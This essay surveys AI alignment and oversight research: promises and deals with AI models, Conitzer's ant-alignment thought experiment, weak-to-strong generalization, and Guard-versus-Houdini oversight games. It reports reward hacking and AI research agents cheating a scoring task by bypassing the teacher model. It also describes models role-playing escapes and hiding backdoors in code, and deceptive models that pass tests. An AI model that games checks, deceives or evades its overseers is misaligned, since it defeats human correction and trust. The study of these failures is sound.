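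The draft acknowledges that an AI might take the policy itself for part of an experiment. A long public record would be better evidence than a single document because it would be harder to fake. However, safety researchers learn a lot by deceiving models, and a strict ban on this would prevent some useful tests. Forethought therefore keeps exceptions, for instance for models that must withstand any input, but each exception gives an AI another reason to wonder whether it is being tested.

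Ants don't judge whether people will keep their word. If someone lures them with honey and then takes it away, they will come just as readily next time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people lose nothing by cheating them. Capuchins avoided experimenters who gave less than they had shown, which created a small incentive to be honest. An AI that remembered broken promises would create a much larger one.

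### What developers have promised and done

Researchers have kept at least one promise of payment to an AI model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving its trainers. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to the publication Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the offer of money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on AI welfare. The experiment is better evidence that a model will object honestly when given a way to do so than that payment will influence it.

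In November 2025, Anthropic promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the weights, or parameters, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised these steps as going beyond those of other AI companies. Keeping the weights matters for deals as well as welfare, because a developer can't compensate a model it has deleted.

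Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that paying users can still talk to it and that it has a newsletter of weekly essays.

Storing weights is cheap, and the company called the promise a low-cost first step. Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its earlier safety policy, which required it to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't keep them under control. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company replaced that requirement with what it described as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company argued that the world might be less safe if responsible developers paused while careless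 ones continued.

That may be a good reason, but it is also what an AI would have to worry about in a deal that pays out years later. The people who made the promise might be sincere and later find that competition had made it too expensive to keep. An AI that knew this history could reasonably believe a promise to store its weights and still ask for any large payment in advance.

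## What would it mean to align a far larger agent with a smaller one?

People would have less need for promises from a superintelligence if it already wanted what they want. Alignment researchers try to bring this about, and most of them ask how to make an AI system follow people's wishes. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2025) asks what people should wish for when the system has options they can't imagine. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he reverses the usual comparison and supposes that ants had somehow been able to shape people's goals.

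He assumes that this works and that people pursue whatever goals the ants give them. He also sets aside whether the arrangement is fair to people. He uses "aligned" to mean that people do what ants want by the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after ants as a kind biologist might. The ants can't enhance their brains to keep up.

### Seven memoirs

Conitzer tells the story as seven short memoirs by people who serve ants, each standing for a different approach to alignment.

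The simplest way to align people with ants is to give the people fixed tasks. They build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so when a disease strikes, they keep building bridges while the colonies die.

In the second memoir, the ants let people choose their own methods and reward them with deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. People then breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop each one beside a colony and spear it, sometimes too late to protect the colony. AI researchers call this reward hacking, earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A careful designer could have foreseen their usual examples, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The ants couldn't have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

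The next three approaches prevent the farms by restricting what people may do.

- People may study the world in their spare time but must act as before. This resembles training an AI system on demonstrations, or forbidding it to act on theories that people don't understand. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it.
- People may only give advice, like an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection.
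- People may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognize. They steer infected ants away from the nest. That isn't enough, and an antifungal drug is off limits.

In the sixth memoir, a few sacred concepts can never change, but people are otherwise free. Nobody may alter an anthill or move ants off the Earth. People therefore fill Mars with laboratories and spread across the galaxy to protect ants from new diseases, meteorites and the aging Sun. The ants survive, but they can never spread to other planets, even if they would like to.

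In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. This resembles training an AI system to infer human preferences from behavior. After much disagreement, the council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in that case, because ants that understood the question would no longer be much like ants.

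He concludes that none of these approaches is completely satisfactory, and that the ones engineers can test today are the least likely to suit a superintelligence. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. But he doesn't think the task is hopeless, because computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect ever to solve efficiently in general.

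The failures aren't equally bad, though. In the four memoirs where disease destroys colonies, the fungus would have come anyway, so the ants are probably no worse off than if people had never existed. The sacred concepts made them miss opportunities. Only the anteater farms clearly leave them worse off. The memoirs therefore support the claim that ants couldn't get every benefit people could provide more strongly than the claim that they couldn't get any worthwhile benefit.

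### How people differ from ants

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have some other kind of AI in mind, and describes five possibilities. AI might be only slightly beyond us, so that a talented person could nearly follow it on any one subject after a lifetime of study. It might be far better than us at some things, such as designing a deadly organism, and worse at others. It might imitate people without much understanding and still be dangerous because of its speed and scale. It might not be superintelligent but still be able to build a superintelligence. Or it might surpass us intellectually in everything but not know what it is like to be human, just as a scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room wouldn't know what it is like to see red.

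He finds the second possibility more realistic than the first. He thinks people are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence already, because they appeared very recently and still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. The third possibility has become harder to believe since he wrote, given proofs like that of the Riemann hypothesis.

The most important difference between people and ants is that people can learn. The ants lose their colonies to the fungus because no one can explain infection to them. People could test a drug without understanding its chemistry, much as the household of 1700 could test the bell. If people limited an AI to actions whose results they could test, they would rule out far fewer actions than the ants did.

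This reply only requires people to understand enough about the results of an action to choose. They don't have to understand everything, which Conitzer reasonably doubts they can. But the reply fails if the results take centuries to appear, can't be reversed, or make sense only in terms of concepts we lack.

A second difference is that AI models learned from human writing, whereas the council had to study ants from the outside. People have written at length about what they would want in situations they had never faced, including travel at nearly the speed of light. But this writing may not settle cases that don't fit our concepts well. People already disagree about whether someone would survive as a copy in a computer, and an AI that had read everything on the subject would find support for both answers. A system that has a human concept may also fail to use it when it answers us, as the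 example of the diamond in the vault showed.

A weaker standard of alignment may also be enough. Minai argues for "bounded alignment", in which an AI agent's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. That is all we expect of decent people and trained animals. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible in principle, because the independence and creativity that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. An agent that keeps learning might also lose the good behavior it started with.

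Conitzer allows that "maybe we can settle for" an agent that almost always acts acceptably, if researchers admit what they are giving up. But people might not recover from a single unacceptable act by a superintelligence, whereas a town can cope with a dog that bites someone once a year.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can't yet test how well people would oversee a superintelligence, but they can let a weak AI model supervise a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began this line of work at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. They measured success by

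share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best possible student 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% across some small gaps |
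| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. A large model has already learned a lot about language, so the labels mainly need to indicate which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap on the language tests. This rose to nearly 80% when training encouraged students to be confident in their own answers, even against the labels.

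The last row of the table is the most worrying, because developers use predictions of human preferences to train AI models to behave well. A student that saw unlimited labels would also learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, and so perform no better than it. In practice, when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Later work supports this concern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that too many of the teacher's labels can eliminate the gain even when the student is much more capable.

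Burns and colleagues point out two reasons their test may be too easy. The large models had read plenty of writing by people who could do these tasks well, but no one can write such examples of superhuman work. And a future model will probably be much better at imitating people than these large models were at imitating small ones.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports giving the problem to nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a test of chat preferences. The AI researchers recovered 97% after five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on computer code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best recovered 75% on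 mathematics but worsened the results on code.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that weak supervision is enough. The AI researchers could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct answers, and overseers of a superintelligence would have no such program. The AI researchers also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. The human researchers caught and disqualified such entries, which they could do because they understood the task. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the successful methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They tested only one version and suspect they applied it badly.

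### People and models as overseers

The evidence on human overseers is mixed. In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than the assistant alone or people without it. But people could get that result by answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest. This strategy helps only while they know things the assistant doesn't, and it never catches the assistant's mistakes on subjects they don't know.

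In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found no overall benefit from two simple methods of helping people check AI answers. In their main experiment, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong. The researchers stress that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

A critic can sometimes help a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this by having strong models solve coding and logic problems while weaker models judged the solutions. Adding a critic clearly improved the judgments in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was about as bad as the judge at recognizing mistakes, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without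 checking them. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer debate.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Many AI models played each other in both roles, and each model got a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess, so a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured on a public website where people vote on models' answers.

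The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, allowing for a chain of Guards where that would help.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players by talking to them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
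| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Success becomes even less likely as the gap widens. For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

These percentages are poor forecasts because the games were simple, the models were only playing villains, and much stronger models now exist. The differences between the games are more informative. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, so progress in AI favored oversight. In Backdoor Code, it favored the Houdinis, although more capable Houdinis mostly got better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them. The outcome therefore depends on the task as well as the capability gap, and developers may be able to choose tasks that favor the overseer.

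### Does a chain of overseers keep the first one's intent?

If a much more capable model is too hard to oversee directly, people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and continue in small steps. Nixon's result showed that intermediate agents don't reduce the number of bits a message needs, so a chain is useful only if it makes each judgment easier.

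Engels and colleagues calculate when it does. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Suppose the last model is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill in each role rises point for point with general ability. Their formula then gives these chances:

| Number of links | Overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model | Overseer has no such advantage |
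|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | Under 0.01% |

If the task favors the overseer, it helps to use a chain of intermediate agents, each overseeing the next larger one, but with too many steps the small risks of failure add up. Otherwise, it is best for the smaller agent to oversee the far larger one directly, though this will almost certainly fail.

Burns and colleagues tried a chain with real models. Two intermediate models clearly improved the final student on chess puzzles, where large gaps were much harder to bridge than small ones. They helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on human preferences.

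The formula also assumes that once an overseer wins, people can trust the next model completely. But each model may pass on a slightly distorted version of what people wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares AI systems that check other AI systems to "a photocopier of a photocopier". If each model in a chain of 20 preserved people's intent 95% of the time, the whole chain would preserve it only 36% of the time.

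In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models taught themselves harder tasks by combining their own answers to easier ones. A model that initially found its way through a single room 99.4% of the time averaged 80.9% on routes through two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. Mistakes in the early stages therefore greatly affect later performance, which is a reason for people to check those stages most carefully.

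Engineers' standard way to keep errors from building up is to have several parts do the same job and take a majority vote. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that this can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies the method to chains of AI models. If a group of checkers corrects the work every few steps, and makes fewer errors than it removes, a chain of any length can stay reliable. For example, if three independent checkers are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

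But AI checkers may not be independent. Copies of the same model share its blind spots, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. Checkers may also lack the information they need. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each checker in a series sees only what the previous one passes on, later checkers can't recover a distinction that an earlier one lost.

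*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on a chain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers the evidence that the next is safe, while people hand over more of the research as the agents improve. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

Suppose an agent writes ten papers that support the safety of its successor, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If those chances were independent, the chance that all ten papers miss it would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and the 10% is the chance that the theory is wrong, then ten papers provide little more assurance than one. People may not notice the shared assumption. Training that rewards agents for convincing reviewers also tends to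 leave the mistakes that reviewers overlook. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the test might be the release of a dangerous system.

This is a serious objection to leaving the whole chain to AI, but it is weaker if people can still test each new model themselves and compare its behavior with what they originally asked for. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found something similar in a simulation of many generations of models. Most strategies it tried ended with deceptive models that scored well on tests. The combination that worked was to improve the evaluators and keep changing the tests. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds that developers should train agents to notice bad behavior in others and explain what is wrong with it. An agent that did this well could help people stay involved further along the chain,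 but only as far as they could follow its explanations.

### Three aims

People might want the agent at the end of the chain to obey their instructions, to serve their interests, or to leave them unharmed and in charge of their own affairs. All three are called "alignment", but they require very different amounts of shared understanding, so how much of it the chain must preserve depends on which one people want.

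To obey an instruction, the larger agent must understand the concepts in it and have some idea of what the speaker meant. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who mistyped an instruction could enter DWIM, and the computer would guess what she had meant, often correctly. Today's AI models are far better at this. But an agent that only obeys can't provide what the smaller agent fails to ask for, such as an antifungal drug that an ant has no way to request.

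An agent that served the ants' interests would supply the drug without being told to. The ants wouldn't have to understand anything, but the larger agent would have to know what was good for them in situations they couldn't conceive of. The ants would also give up control, because they couldn't tell good care from bad. If Conitzer's council decided to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

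Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and be inclined to act on them. But he points out that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with lizards. People who want an AI to serve their interests presumably don't want it to do that, even if it is right.

Leaving the smaller agent unharmed requires the least agreement about what is good. Biologists can protect a rare species of ant by preserving its habitat, without knowing what any ant wants. Similarly, an AI can treat large changes to the things people rely on as a warning sign. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on Attainable Utility Preservation, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for actions that greatly change its ability to achieve a range of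 other goals. In the newer version, several weak overseers score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the action's scores and the alternative's. The overseers only need to notice when an action would change something they measure, even if they disagree about what the agent should do.

The system becomes more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. In a test on software tasks, this allowed weaker overseers to restrain a stronger model that was trying to cause harm. But it depends on someone noticing the harm, and the first harmful action could still be a disaster. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since it would have left the ants to the fungus.

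People would lose less than ants would if an AI mostly left them alone, because people can work on their own diseases. They could also ask the AI for a particular drug, test it and then decide whether to use it, so the AI would obey them and they would stay in charge. For most purposes, this seems a better goal than asking a superintelligence to work out what is good for people, although progress would be slower and some opportunities would be missed.

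But staying in charge requires more than staying unharmed. An AI that only answers questions could still steer people by choosing what to tell them, and they might not notice. People also need some way to keep AI systems serving them over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems after people have lost control of which ones get copied. If serving people reduces a system's rate of copying by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 such generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned systems to purely self-interested ones falls to about 8% of what it was. The aligned systems keep their share of the population only if people can still offer them benefits and withhold those benefits from the others.
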